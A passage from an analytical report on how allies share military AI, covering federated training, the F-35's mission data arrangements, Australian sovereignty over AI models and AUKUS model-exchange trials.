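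This removes the need to trust whoever runs the server to keep each partner's update secret, which matters if the server is in the United States and the partners are not. It fails with only two partners, because A can subtract its own 8,000 from the total and find B's 4,000. It also makes a backdoor harder to catch, because the server can't inspect individual updates. Partners can get similar secrecy from homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but *A Comprehensive Review on Understanding the Decentralized and Collaborative Approach* (2025) notes that it takes a lot of computing power.

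*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about a single record, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. In its strict form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e<sup>ε</sup>*, where a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. Partners then need less security trust in everyone who receives the model, including future recipients. But the noise makes the model less accurate, and protecting one record may not protect a military secret. If 2,000 recordings come from the same hidden microphone, the model can still reveal what the microphone hears even though each recording is protected. The noise can instead be set to hide a partner's entire contribution, but in a coalition of three this would probably prevent the model from learning much of what that partner's data could add.

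*Protected hardware* runs the training or averaging in a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read. The processor produces a signed statement of which program it is running, so partners can check the program before sending anything. They then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, rather than the computer's owner, to keep what they send secure. If that manufacturer is American, an ally that wants to depend less on Washington gains little.

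All three methods mainly replace security trust. They don't show that B labelled its images correctly, so the partners still need technical trust in each other's data. They don't replace political trust either, because each partner gets a copy of the shared model and can keep it after leaving the coalition. Kotevska and colleagues describe research on watermarks that would show which participant leaked a copy, which could help enforce originator control after a leak.

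Each partner also has to run training software that someone else may have written on a computer that can read its secret data. Kotevska and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers sign the software they have checked, and that each site decide whose signatures to accept. Allies could then share the inspection work without all having to trust the same inspector.

To retrain a model after a country withdraws its data, engineers need a list of the data they used. Barclay and colleagues adapt a method from manufacturing, where companies record which batch of bolts went into which machine. Their system would also record the data owners' terms of use.

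### The programme's experiments

*Federated AI for building AI Solutions across Multiple Agencies* (Verma, Julier and Cirincione, 2018) reports the clearest experiment, which divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits, rather than military data, among ten simulated agencies. A neural network trained on all the images in one place classified 98.8 per cent correctly. When the researchers divided the images at random, federated averaging came close to that figure after enough rounds. A single model passed from agency to agency did about as well.

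The researchers then gave each agency only one digit, so that one had all the zeros and another all the ones. Averaging improved the model very slowly. The travelling model never exceeded 10 per cent accuracy, because it labelled every image as the last digit it had trained on. When the researchers gave every agency 128 samples of each digit, about 2 per cent of the total, accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the random split.

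Forces that patrol different areas collect different data, so they resemble the agencies with one digit each more than those with a random mixture. Federated learning may therefore work worst in the coalitions that need it most, and the remedy is to share some data. But a security officer can check 128 images by hand before releasing them, and could not do the same for several thousand hours of video. The experiment is otherwise weak evidence about war, because digits are easy to recognise and none of the simulated agencies was careless or hostile.

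Another group tested a way to avoid sending even a small sample. One organisation trained a generator of artificial data under differential privacy and gave it to a second organisation, which used it alongside its own small dataset to detect network intrusions. According to DAIS ITA's *Summary of Accomplishments* (2021), this method was more accurate than two simpler ones, even with an *ε* of 0.18. At that value, under the strict definition of differential privacy, including any single record could make a result at most about 20 per cent more likely.

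Most of this work stayed in the laboratory. DAIS ITA rated both one-shot federation and its defence against backdoors at level 3 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles at level 1 to successful use in operations at level 9. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020), also from the programme, used recorded video and sound from live exercises, but to test how AI detects and explains events, not how allies train a model together. According to the final report, several results were moving into more advanced civil and military programmes.

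### One model from three nuclear weapons laboratories

Federated training has since run on classified computers, though only inside one government. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, hold separate datasets that they can't easily share. They built a joint language model called Chandler, according to Sandia Lab News' December 2025 article *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. They hope such models will shorten the modernisation of the nuclear deterrent, which takes more than a decade according to Sandia's *ASC Federated Models*.

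*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes how the team first practised on public scientific papers, splitting a collection of about 2 billion tokens, or fragments of text, three ways. The laboratories started with Meta's Llama models, trained them further and averaged the weights over eight rounds. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the whole collection in one place took 45 hours. Federated training took 28 hours, including any time spent waiting for a computer, because the three sites worked in parallel. Carlson gives no scores comparing how well the two resulting models answered questions.

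A separate civilian project gives better evidence on quality. Its researchers divided chemistry problems by subject among four American supercomputers and used federated averaging to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Kotevska and colleagues report that the model's error measure fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and that the model consistently beat those each site had trained alone. The sites had different specialities, as coalition partners would, yet averaging worked much better than it had with one digit per agency. One likely reason is that all four sites started from the same capable language model, while the digit classifiers learned only from their own data.

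By September 2026 the weapons laboratories had moved their system to larger classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and had trained models on their own restricted data. Only weights pass between the sites. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated a way to measure how much such weights leak about the training data at this scale, and that researchers have tested the newer forms of differential privacy only in controlled settings. The laboratories rely on other controls and on reviews before release. Sandia Lab News reports that researchers are still working to keep the model from memorising the data.

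All three laboratories belong to the same nuclear security agency, so they have far less reason to suspect one another than three countries would. Even so, their executives had to sign a memorandum of understanding before the labs could share the model weights. Allies would need a similar agreement between governments.

### Allied projects in 2025 and 2026

Companies now offer federated training to allied forces. Scaleout, a Swedish firm, developed a system called FEDAIR under DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups. It updates models on drones, operators' tablets and field command posts, which send only the updates to a central server. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout is working with AI Verse, a company that makes artificial training images. AI Verse says that defence organisations operating in Ukraine use or test its images,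 but nobody has independently verified how much the images improve performance. Any improvement from them would not show that federated training works.

International Security Expo's *Secure Fire Coordination for Allied Coalitions* advertises a demonstration in which partners use protected hardware to analyse sonar data and mine risks together without exposing the underlying files. This could help allies choose a safe route for a convoy. However, it is a supplier's description of joint analysis, so it does not show whether the hardware works for joint training.

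No group of allied governments appears to have announced that it uses a federated model in operations. The AUKUS countries have exchanged and retrained models in field trials, which requires them to trust one another with the models themselves.

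## The F-35 and who may change an ally's software

Allies that train a model together each keep a copy that they can continue to change. A country that buys the F-35, an American fighter made by Lockheed Martin, owns the aircraft but may change only a small part of its software. The F-35 is a precedent for shared military AI, though it is not mainly an AI system. The United States has spent about two decades deciding which parts of the same advanced software each ally may change. Nineteen governments have agreed to buy the aircraft, and seven of them are partners that share the development costs with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service.

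### Mission data files

An F-35's sensors pick up radar signals from the ground, ships and other aircraft. To tell an enemy missile battery from a friendly radar, the aircraft compares those signals with its mission data files, which describe known radars and other threats. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says the files also determine how the sensors search. A full set of files, called a mission data load, covers one region, so an aircraft that moves from the Baltic to the Pacific needs a new one. The files also help the aircraft's planning system plot the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect it.

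If Russia changes the signal of a radar near the Polish border, an F-35 with an old mission data file may not recognise the radar, or may mistake it for something harmless. Specialists therefore add the new signal to the file and test the file in a laboratory with the aircraft's real electronic equipment. In *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, Aronson describes how simulators feed that equipment imitation threats while staff watch screens like those in the cockpit. Once the file is in use, pilots review recordings of their flights and report any errors in the file.

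This cycle is a lot like retraining a classifier on new examples, except that specialists can open the file and find the entry for the Russian radar, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

Changing a mission data file does not change the aircraft's own software. The American side keeps the source code, the text that programmers edit to alter a program. Lockheed Martin also keeps key data rights that give it substantial control over maintenance, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. An ally that wants the aircraft to do something new usually has to ask the Americans to add it.

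### What each country obtained

Britain originally asked for its own mission data laboratory. According to posts by the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Britain repeated the request in 2006 and the United States refused in 2009, assuming that its partners would trust it to act in good faith. In October 2014 the head of the F-35 programme office, Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, announced a compromise. *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs* explains that partners would get laboratories, which would also ease the American laboratory's workload, but at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

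The partners work there under American rules. The U.S. Air Force's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* says that American policy forbids the partners to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Only American citizens may perform certain tasks, to protect critical technology. The table gives the Air Force's staffing figures from before May 2026, when a new unit, the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron, took over the work.

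| Country | Shared the development costs | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain and Canada | Yes | A joint laboratory, with 40 British and 20 Australian staff beside 30 Americans |
| Italy and Norway | Yes | A joint laboratory, with 8 Italian and 7 Norwegian staff beside 35 Americans |
| Denmark and the Netherlands | Yes | Support from a laboratory with 40 American staff |
| Belgium, Japan, Poland and South Korea | No | Support from the same American-staffed laboratory |
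| Israel | No | The right to install its own software, do its own heavy maintenance and operate outside the American logistics network |
| Turkey | Yes, until its removal | Removal in 2019, without the aircraft it had paid for |

According to TWZ, Israel is the only operator free to change its F-35s without permission, and it has a special test aircraft to support its fleet. But it still depends on the United States for some things, and in a war it wanted American help quickly. *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say* (Losey, 2023) quotes an American congressman who said the programme had moved at "breakneck speed" to get new capabilities and spare parts to Israel.

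Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme after it bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. Turkish companies had made parts for the jet for years, so the programme had to find other suppliers. TWZ writes that other partners supported the decision to remove Turkey, but the Australian National Audit Office's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2025) calls it a "unilateral decision" by the American government.

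### Money, timing, security and politics

Money explains part of the pattern. The countries that use the Florida laboratories pay the full cost of the work, and only development partners got laboratories with their own staff. Australia had spent A$121.1 million on its laboratory contract with the American government by mid-2024. A later contract, worth up to $213.3 million, included a new production and test line for Australia and Britain, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*. But Denmark and the Netherlands also shared the development costs, and they still rely on the American-staffed laboratory. Israel did not share those costs, yet it has the most freedom to change its software. The United States removed Turkey from the programme even though Turkey had helped pay for it.

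Timing mattered too. Washington refused Britain a laboratory in 2009 but offered one on American soil five years later, when its own laboratory had too much work. Britain had probably not become much more trustworthy by then. AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020) noted that the laboratory kept Canada in its name even though Canada had backed away from buying the aircraft. Canada rejoined as an equal partner when it later decided to buy.

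Security trust may explain why Australia, Britain and Canada share a laboratory, though even they have to do the work in Florida. All three belong to the Five Eyes, and countries that already exchange intelligence about enemy radars can more easily write files about them together. Security trust explains Turkey's removal better, because a Russian radar operating near F-35s could have helped Moscow learn how to detect them. But Turkey's purchase of the Russian system was also a political signal, so the two kinds of trust are hard to separate here.

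Israel's terms are the hardest to explain, and the United States has not published its reasons for granting them. Israel negotiated for independence, and its political standing in Washington and strong electronics industry probably both helped. If politics decided the matter, other allies cannot earn the same terms just by paying more or guarding secrets better.

### What auditors found

The public evidence on how well the allied laboratories work is limited but fairly positive. The joint Australian, British and Canadian laboratory opened in February 2020. In August 2022 it produced a mission data file for the aircraft's 30P07 software, which the Australian National Audit Office (2024) lists as a key milestone. The Americans had released that software to their squadrons in May 2022, so the laboratory took about three months to catch up. Italy's team finished its first file ahead of schedule,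 and its leader said the work would have taken much longer without American training.

Bad weather and a shortage of workers delayed the laboratory's extension by six months early on, and installing and approving an American security system later delayed it by another six. The existing laboratory can cope in the medium term, according to the Australian project summaries. However, the auditors' review in the Australian National Audit Office's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2023) did not cover forecasts or assessments of capability, so this may be only the defence department's own view. No public figures show how quickly the allied laboratories respond to a new threat, or how often their files identify a radar correctly.

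In its 2020 report, DOT&E found that the American laboratory could not test files under realistic conditions. Each of its two test lines had eight channels for generating accurate radar signals, up from three, but the F-35 programme office's analysis had recommended 16 to 20. A file might therefore pass in the laboratory but fail in a war, where the aircraft would meet more radars at once. The programme office had also cut funding for test flights of new files. The laboratory's tools were cumbersome, and each worked only with a particular version of the aircraft's software.

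That software has been late and faulty. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, Lockheed Martin planned three test versions of one update and needed at least 13. Squadrons should have received it in March 2023 but were still waiting in September 2025. In the last year of that period, testers filed 17 fault reports, many of them about functions that had worked before. Retraining a neural network can also break functions that previously worked.

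British and Australian staff belong to the joint team that tests these updates. But according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026), Britain had not seen the 2026 edition of the annual American report on F-35 production and modernisation. The Pentagon had blocked the report's publication for the first time in two decades. An ally can therefore own the aircraft, write its mission data and help test it, yet still lack some of the assurance data.

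### The "kill switch" dispute of 2025

In March 2025, after Washington cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s remotely. The programme office replied, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could use its aircraft to defend itself without anyone's consent. TWZ found no evidence of a remote switch either. Outsiders cannot inspect the source code to rule one out, but nobody has produced a good reason to believe one exists.

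The denials did not address the separate possibility that the United States could stop supporting an ally. If it did, the ally's aircraft could still take off the next morning. Over the following months, their mission data would go out of date as the enemy changed its radars, and the ally's staff could no longer use the laboratory in Florida. Spare parts would run short. Many electronic units are sealed, so the ally would have to send them to approved facilities for repair. Fortune's *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) reported a similar warning that delayed updates could put a whole fleet out of action.

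It is unclear how long this would take. The aircraft normally relies on a logistics network that orders parts and loads mission data. In 2020 DOT&E wanted the programme to schedule a 30-day demonstration without that network by mid-2021. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a DOT&E report, says that DOT&E approved only a limited test in August 2023 and asked for tests under more conditions to follow. Even with full support, the aircraft are often unable to fly missions. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which an aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025.

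In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, told a radio station that owners could "jailbreak" the F-35, meaning they could force it to accept software its maker has not approved. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the claim. Even if he is right, somebody would have to write reliable updates without the source code, and the Netherlands has no other fighter to use if those updates fail.

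Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real but thinks critics worry about the wrong part of it, because a country that also needs American satellites, targeting and missiles would have bigger problems than its mission data. He is right about a large war fought with American equipment. But a country could replace its missiles one type at a time, while he estimates that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

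The United States also depends on its allies to some extent. European companies make parts of the aircraft, and cutting off one customer would frighten the others. That makes a cut-off less likely but gives the customer no say in the decision.

### Australian Eyes Only and the trained model

Australia took up the same question for AI around the start of September 2026, when its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to San Francisco and said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia. He cited the country's stability, infrastructure and Five Eyes membership. *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks what would make an American company's AI Australian enough to count as sovereign.

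The article begins with the marking Australian Eyes Only, or AUSTEO. Suppose Australia spends years using AUSTEO intelligence to improve an American defence model, which becomes better at identifying an adversary's submarines. Like NATO's data labels, the marking stays on the original files. It does not determine who controls the model's new ability, which came from both the Australian secrets and the American model.

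The Lowy Institute article also points out that Anthropic releases and retires models in quick succession, so its customers have to keep moving to the next one. Australia could negotiate perfect access to a model and find within six months that Anthropic had replaced it. The article concludes that Australia needs control over how the capability develops, because no single product can be a sovereign capability. Its main precedent is the F-35, whose owners also depend on continued access to software.

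The argument about markings is partly right, but the problem is older than it suggests. Analysts already turn secret intelligence about radars into mission data files that improve the aircraft, and governments protect those files. Australia could protect a model trained on secrets in the same way, by marking its weights AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) and keeping them on Australian computers.

The main difference is that the Australian part of an AI model is harder to separate from the American part. A mission data file is separate from the aircraft's software, but training on Australian recordings may change weights throughout an American model. Engineers can avoid this by storing the changes in a separate file, called an adapter, that the original model uses when it runs. Australia could own and classify the adapter much as it does a mission data file. But an adapter works only with the model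 it was made for, so it would be useless if Australia could no longer run that model.

### Contracts, local weights and replaceable models

Australia could protect itself in three ways, each of which would solve a different part of the problem.

| Protection | If the supplier retires the model | If Washington blocks access | Who controls what the model learned from AUSTEO data |
|---|---|---|---|
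| A contract | Australia gets notice, and perhaps longer support | Little help | Australia on paper, if the supplier keeps its word |
| Weights held in Australia | The old model keeps working without improvements | The old model keeps working | Australia, if the weights stay secure |
| Replaceable models | Australia moves to another model | Australia moves to another model, if it has one that Washington can't block | Australia, if it keeps the data and trains each replacement itself |

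A *contract* could require the supplier to give years of notice before retiring a model, and forbid it from training other models on Australian data. But the contract could not override American law. During the June 2026 ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models, neither an American-run data centre in Sydney nor the AUKUS licence exemption would have preserved Australia's access. A contract might bring compensation after such a ban, but the navy would still be without its model.

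Holding the weights in Australia would remove the danger of a sudden shutdown. Australia could also keep using a retired model, though it would miss the upgrade. How much missing an upgrade matters depends on the task. A two-year-old model might still recognise submarines well, since navies replace them slowly. A model that defends networks could fall behind within months, because attackers would be using newer models.

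The main obstacle is that the supplier would have to trust Australia to protect its most valuable product from theft. Australia could instead start from weights that a company has published, though the model might be less capable. For narrow jobs such as classifying sonar recordings, Australia may not need a frontier model and could train its own.

*Replaceable models* are the best answer to the Lowy Institute's point about retirement. If Australia keeps its recordings, labels and a good set of tests, it can train the next model on them and check whether it is at least as good as the old one. This would be expensive because engineers would have to repeat the training and testing for each new model. It would also work only if the next supplier let Australia train the model on secret data in a place Australia controls.

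### Sharing rules instead of a model

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, build a full proposal around replaceable models. They wrote it after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude, which showed that a supplier's policies could restrict what a government does. Their aim is "decision sovereignty", which means that the state keeps control of six things:

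- which kinds of output may inform which actions
- which model handles each task, and what happens if it fails
- when to change, update or restore a model
- what the system must refuse or pass to a person
- the records of what the system did
- final approval of any action

An F-35 owner has only some of these powers. The Swiss government says it can decide alone when to use its aircraft, which gives it final approval, but the Americans decide what the next version of the software contains.

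In Wei and Shu's design, the supplier's model only produces analysis. Software that the state owns converts the analysis into a common format, so the rest of the system does not depend on how one model presents its results. The software then checks the result against the state's rules, sends serious cases to a person, and records which model and version produced the answer. No output can trigger an attack by itself. If a supplier withdraws its model, the software sends the work to another model or uses a simpler method.

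The proposal also suggests how allies could work together without sharing a model. Suppose Australia and Japan patrol the same sea with submarine classifiers from different companies. They agree that every report must show the source of the recording and the version of the classifier. They also agree that neither navy will act on a report until a second sensor has confirmed it and an officer has approved the action. Each navy can then use the other's reports under rules it knows, without having to reveal its own weights or recordings, and can replace its classifier without asking the other.

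On the six-level scale, this would be interface compatibility and shared outputs, with some assurance data in the records. It would require much less security trust between the allies than exchanging models does. But they would need enough political trust to agree on when a machine's report justifies force, and that could be harder than agreeing on a message format. Shared rules, like NATO's message formats, don't make the reports accurate, so the Australians would still need the Japanese classifier's test results.

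Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual. They ran no experiments and withhold the inner workings of their system as trade secrets, so it's unclear how well any of this would work under pressure. Replacing a model is also harder than their diagram of layers suggests. Two models that score the same in tests can fail on different recordings, and officers who have learned the weaknesses of one would have to learn those of the other.

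A more serious weakness for Australia is that Wei and Shu worry mainly about companies, while Australia also has to worry about the American government. Replacing Anthropic's model with OpenAI's would protect Australia from a change in one company's policy, but Washington could restrict both models on the same day. At least one of the replacements would need to be a model that Australia already holds, even if that model is worse than the others.

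Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Australia could test this during an exercise by switching off the main model without warning and counting how many submarines the navy misses with the backup.

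## AUKUS: exchanging and retraining models among three nations

In trials since 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States have exchanged trained models, retrained them together and run them on a mixed fleet of drones. This is joint model integration, the deepest of the six sharing levels, and no other group of allies appears to have publicly documented sharing at this level.

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States exchange and retrain AI models under AUKUS, the partnership they announced in 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, such as AI, undersea drones and hypersonic missiles.

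### The licence exemption

Older treaties with Australia and Britain exempt approved groups of users from American arms-export licences, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the treaties exclude some military items and so may not cover everything AUKUS needs.

Congress therefore told the State Department to write a new exemption. It would apply once the president certified that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to American ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*. Both countries changed their rules to match. Australia amended its defence trade law, and Britain issued an open general licence, which allows a whole class of exports without a separate application for each.

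The American exemption, section 126.7 of the arms export regulations, took effect on 1 September 2024. The current text is in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a final rule published that December. A transfer needs no licence if it meets these conditions:

- It takes place to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved is a registered American company or person, a national government body, or an "authorised user", meaning a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted and listed.
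- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value is below the level at which Congress must be told, and the transfer does not involve making major military equipment abroad.
- The sender includes the standard statement of where the item may go.

Classified items can qualify. By the end of 2025 there were more than 700 authorised users.

Under the exemption, a company in Virginia can, for example, send the weights of a vehicle detector to an authorised user in Adelaide without a licence. If the deal also includes a small image-labelling firm in Perth that is not on the list of authorised users, the whole transaction loses the exemption. The Adelaide company also needs American permission to give the detector to a Japanese partner, or to export a product of its own that it built using the American technical data. The United States therefore keeps something very like originator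 control over what it shares under the exemption.

The territorial condition works poorly for armed forces, because they often fight abroad. In the final rule, the State Department added a second exemption for contractors who work alongside the three countries' forces overseas. This exemption covers only items that first left the United States under a licence or other approval.

Canada, a Five Eyes member, has an older exemption with different terms. A commenter asked the department to add Canada to the new arrangement, but it replied that the law did not provide for this. The department also refused a request to let AUKUS items pass more freely to NATO and Five Eyes countries.

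Two of the first AUKUS trials took place before the exemption existed. Governments have other legal routes for joint research, so the exemption matters more to the companies that have to turn an experiment into a product.

### Whether the exemption covers AI

The Excluded Technology List has no entry for AI as such, according to a December 2025 copy in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*. An early draft would have excluded certain source code, but the US State Department dropped that entry completely (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2024). This was a gain for AI developers, because engineers can do much less to adapt a program if they can't edit its source code.

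At least one kind of military AI seems to be eligible. The American munitions list, published in the eCFR, controls systems that let an uncrewed vessel detect and steer around hazards on its own, and the exclusion list does not include that entry.

Other AI systems may need a licence because of the equipment they belong to. The list excludes some military electronics, a category that includes sonar, along with directly related technical data. A classifier for submarine sounds could therefore need a licence even when a detector for lorries does not. The list also excludes certain anti-tamper devices not yet installed in the product they protect, so a supplier sealing its model inside such a device may need a licence to ship the device separately. Items that fit no other category of the munitions list are also excluded unless the State Department decides otherwise, so a new kind of AI weapon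 could need a licence.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the final rule did not shorten the list. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow it. It is unclear how far they have got.

The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and estimated that the list would have kept about 18 per cent of them out of the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, well within the legal targets of 30 or 45 days. Because the department counted a box of spare parts and a secret sonar program as one request each, the 18 per cent figure is of little use for judging how the list affects AI. Unless the licence already covers updates, 16.6 days, though short for a torpedo, is a long wait for a detector that has to recognise a drone the enemy started flying last week.

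Some companies complained that becoming an authorised user was slow, burdensome and different in each country. The department replied that it had since simplified the process. Other companies wanted the three governments to align their exclusion lists more closely. The department said that it was working on this, but that the lists would not match perfectly because national laws and policies differ, so a company still has to check more than one list. Two commenters opposed the exemption altogether, arguing that it could lead to unsecured trade in munitions.

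One commenter wanted the three countries to adopt common cyber security standards, which the department called outside the scope of the rule. That is a fair legal answer, but the question matters for AI because once hundreds of organisations may hold a model's weights, a thief only needs to break into the least secure of them.

### Upavon, April 2023

The first AUKUS AI trial took place on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. According to Savage's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial*, the equipment included two types of drone aircraft, an uncrewed ground vehicle, a British Challenger 2 tank and an armoured troop carrier of Eastern Bloc design. The drones flew as a swarm to find and track military targets, and some of the armoured vehicles presumably served as those targets.

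Engineers from the three countries had developed joint models. They retrained the models to recognise new targets while the drones were in the air, and the partners shared both the data and the models. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the partners used the exchanged models on their drones and did the retraining "at the edge", meaning on or near the aircraft rather than in a distant data centre.

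The announcements don't describe the method, but retraining of this kind usually follows these steps. A drone films a vehicle that its model can't recognize. An analyst labels the vehicle in some of the frames. A computer trains the model further on those frames, mixed with older ones so that it can still recognize the vehicles from earlier training. Engineers check the new version and send it to the other drones.

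The size of the update determines how quickly it arrives. A detector with 10 million weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes, or 160 million bits. A radio link that carries 1 million bits a second would need 160 seconds to send it. If engineers retrain only the last few layers, which hold 100,000 weights, they can send just those weights in 1.6 seconds.

Retraining a model in flight makes an ally's test results outdated within minutes. The partners could limit this by agreeing on a fixed set of test images and letting the drones switch to a retrained model only if it finds at least as many of the known targets as the current one and raises no more false alarms. They would then have to share the test images as well as the model.

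The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* calls the demonstration a success and lists the exchange of models and the retraining in flight among its firsts. The announcement is good evidence that the three governments were willing to give one another working models. It is weak evidence that the models were any good, because it does not report how many targets the drones found or missed, or whether the retrained models were better than the originals.

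### Project Convergence, 2024

The second trial was part of Project Convergence, an American-led exercise for testing new technology. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint AUKUS team retrained AI and loaded it onto the drones, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The purpose had moved from surveillance towards attack. The British account describes drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets on the ground. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the strikes were simulated.

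Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its AI only on American operational data. The United States is usually the supplier in these arrangements, but it also has gaps to fill, because American drones will have filmed some landscapes and vehicles far more than others. Sablon also spoke of plans to "federate" AI across the coalition, which may simply mean that the partners pass data and models to one another rather than use federated averaging.

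The British government reported "significant improvements" since Upavon but gave no measurements from either trial. It called the later trial the first use of autonomy and AI sensing in a real-time military environment, although the Pentagon had already described the drones at Upavon as tracking targets in real time.

### Sonobuoys from three navies

The partners then held trials at sea. In October 2024, operators in the United States remotely controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled others off the American coast. The Australian Department of Defence describes this and later trials in an overview of AUKUS work. Letting an ally steer a vessel requires a different kind of trust from giving it a model, because the owner can take back control of a vessel but not a model's weights.

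Exercise Talisman Sabre, held in Australia in July 2025, included two AI trials. In one, the partners used AI and autonomous vehicles in the air, on land and at sea to detect and delay a landing at Shoalwater Bay. A military headquarters directed the operation, and the strikes were again simulated.

In the other trial, Australia ran jointly developed algorithms on a P-8A, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. These aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up sound with underwater microphones and transmit it by radio. The algorithms analysed data from all three nations' sonobuoys. Navies guard such recordings closely, so this trial is probably better evidence of security trust than one in which a swarm of drones looks for tanks.

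Combining the buoys' recordings is harder if the three countries use different microphones, because the same submarine will sound slightly different on each. If most recordings of one class of submarine came from American buoys, a model might learn to recognise the American buoy rather than the submarine. It would do well in a test on the same mixture of recordings but fail when an Australian buoy picked up that submarine. The partners could check for this by training the model on recordings from two countries' buoys and testing it on the third's.

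The Australian department says the algorithms allow forces to find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it gives no times or error rates. Without accuracy, false alarms could take up more time than the software saves. For example, if it saved an operator nine minutes but raised three false alarms that each took the crew 20 minutes to investigate, the aircraft would lose 51 minutes overall.

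Japan took part in the same exercise, working with the AUKUS countries on sending instructions to a large undersea drone by sound. The Australian account does not mention Japan receiving any of the jointly developed models. Japan's role resembles work on interface compatibility, while the AUKUS partners ran shared algorithms on shared data.

### What the official accounts report

In March 2026 the partners tested drones at the British Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain. A shared command hub let them exchange mission data and sensor information in near real time.

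| Trial | What the partners shared | Platform | Result in the official accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upavon, April 2023 | Models and data, with retraining in flight | The partners' drones | Success, without error rates |
| Project Convergence, 2024 | AI that a joint team retrained and loaded | Several drones from each country | Improvement since Upavon, without figures |
| Talisman Sabre, July 2025 | AI and autonomy technology | Air, land and sea vehicles | Simulated strikes and surveillance, without figures |
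| P-8A, July 2025 | Joint algorithms and three nations' sonobuoy data | An Australian aircraft | Faster than operators alone, without times |
| Army Warfighting Experiment, March 2026 | Mission and sensor data | Drones and other national platforms | Near real-time exchange, without a measured delay |

The sharing in the 2026 experiment, as announced, was shallower than in the trial three years earlier. The announcement describes an exchange of data and does not mention models. The partners may have moved on to the more mundane problem of connecting equipment that soldiers will use, or the announcement, which is only a few sentences long, may have left the models out.

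A useful test would measure how many fewer vehicles a model finds when it runs on an ally's drones instead of its own country's. With one model and one type of drone from each country, there are nine combinations, of which three are home pairs from the same country and six are swapped pairs from different countries. If the home pairs found 90 per cent of the vehicles and the swapped pairs found 70 per cent, the partners would know that they had to retrain a model before lending it. They may well have run such tests and kept the results secret, since an enemy would want to know which vehicles the drones miss.

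### Slow delivery

Pillar II has eight areas of work, including AI and autonomy. By early 2026, critics were calling the pillar a "solution in search of a problem", as the United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) reports. They thought its agenda was too broad to produce the quick results governments had promised, and some current and former officials wanted to concentrate on one project.

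The centre itself is more sympathetic. It credits the three governments with aligning their export controls, running competitions for companies and making their systems work better together. It recommends that they build large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, link their work to an American targeting network and hold a competition on military supply.

AUKUS defence ministers meeting in Singapore on 30 May 2026 announced Pillar II's first "signature project", new equipment for undersea drones. They expect deliveries to start in 2027, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). David Nockels, the Australian official responsible for Pillar II, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the project shows how AUKUS can deliver "at pace".

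Setting a delivery date answers the critics better than another trial would have, but the partners still have to meet it. Even if they do, almost four years will have passed since Upavon. Lack of trust can't easily explain the delay, because the three governments were exchanging models before they had an export exemption. The critics' explanation, that the agenda has too many parts, is more convincing. High trust lets allies share a model, but someone still has to decide what it is for and pay to put it into service.

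### Payloads for undersea drones

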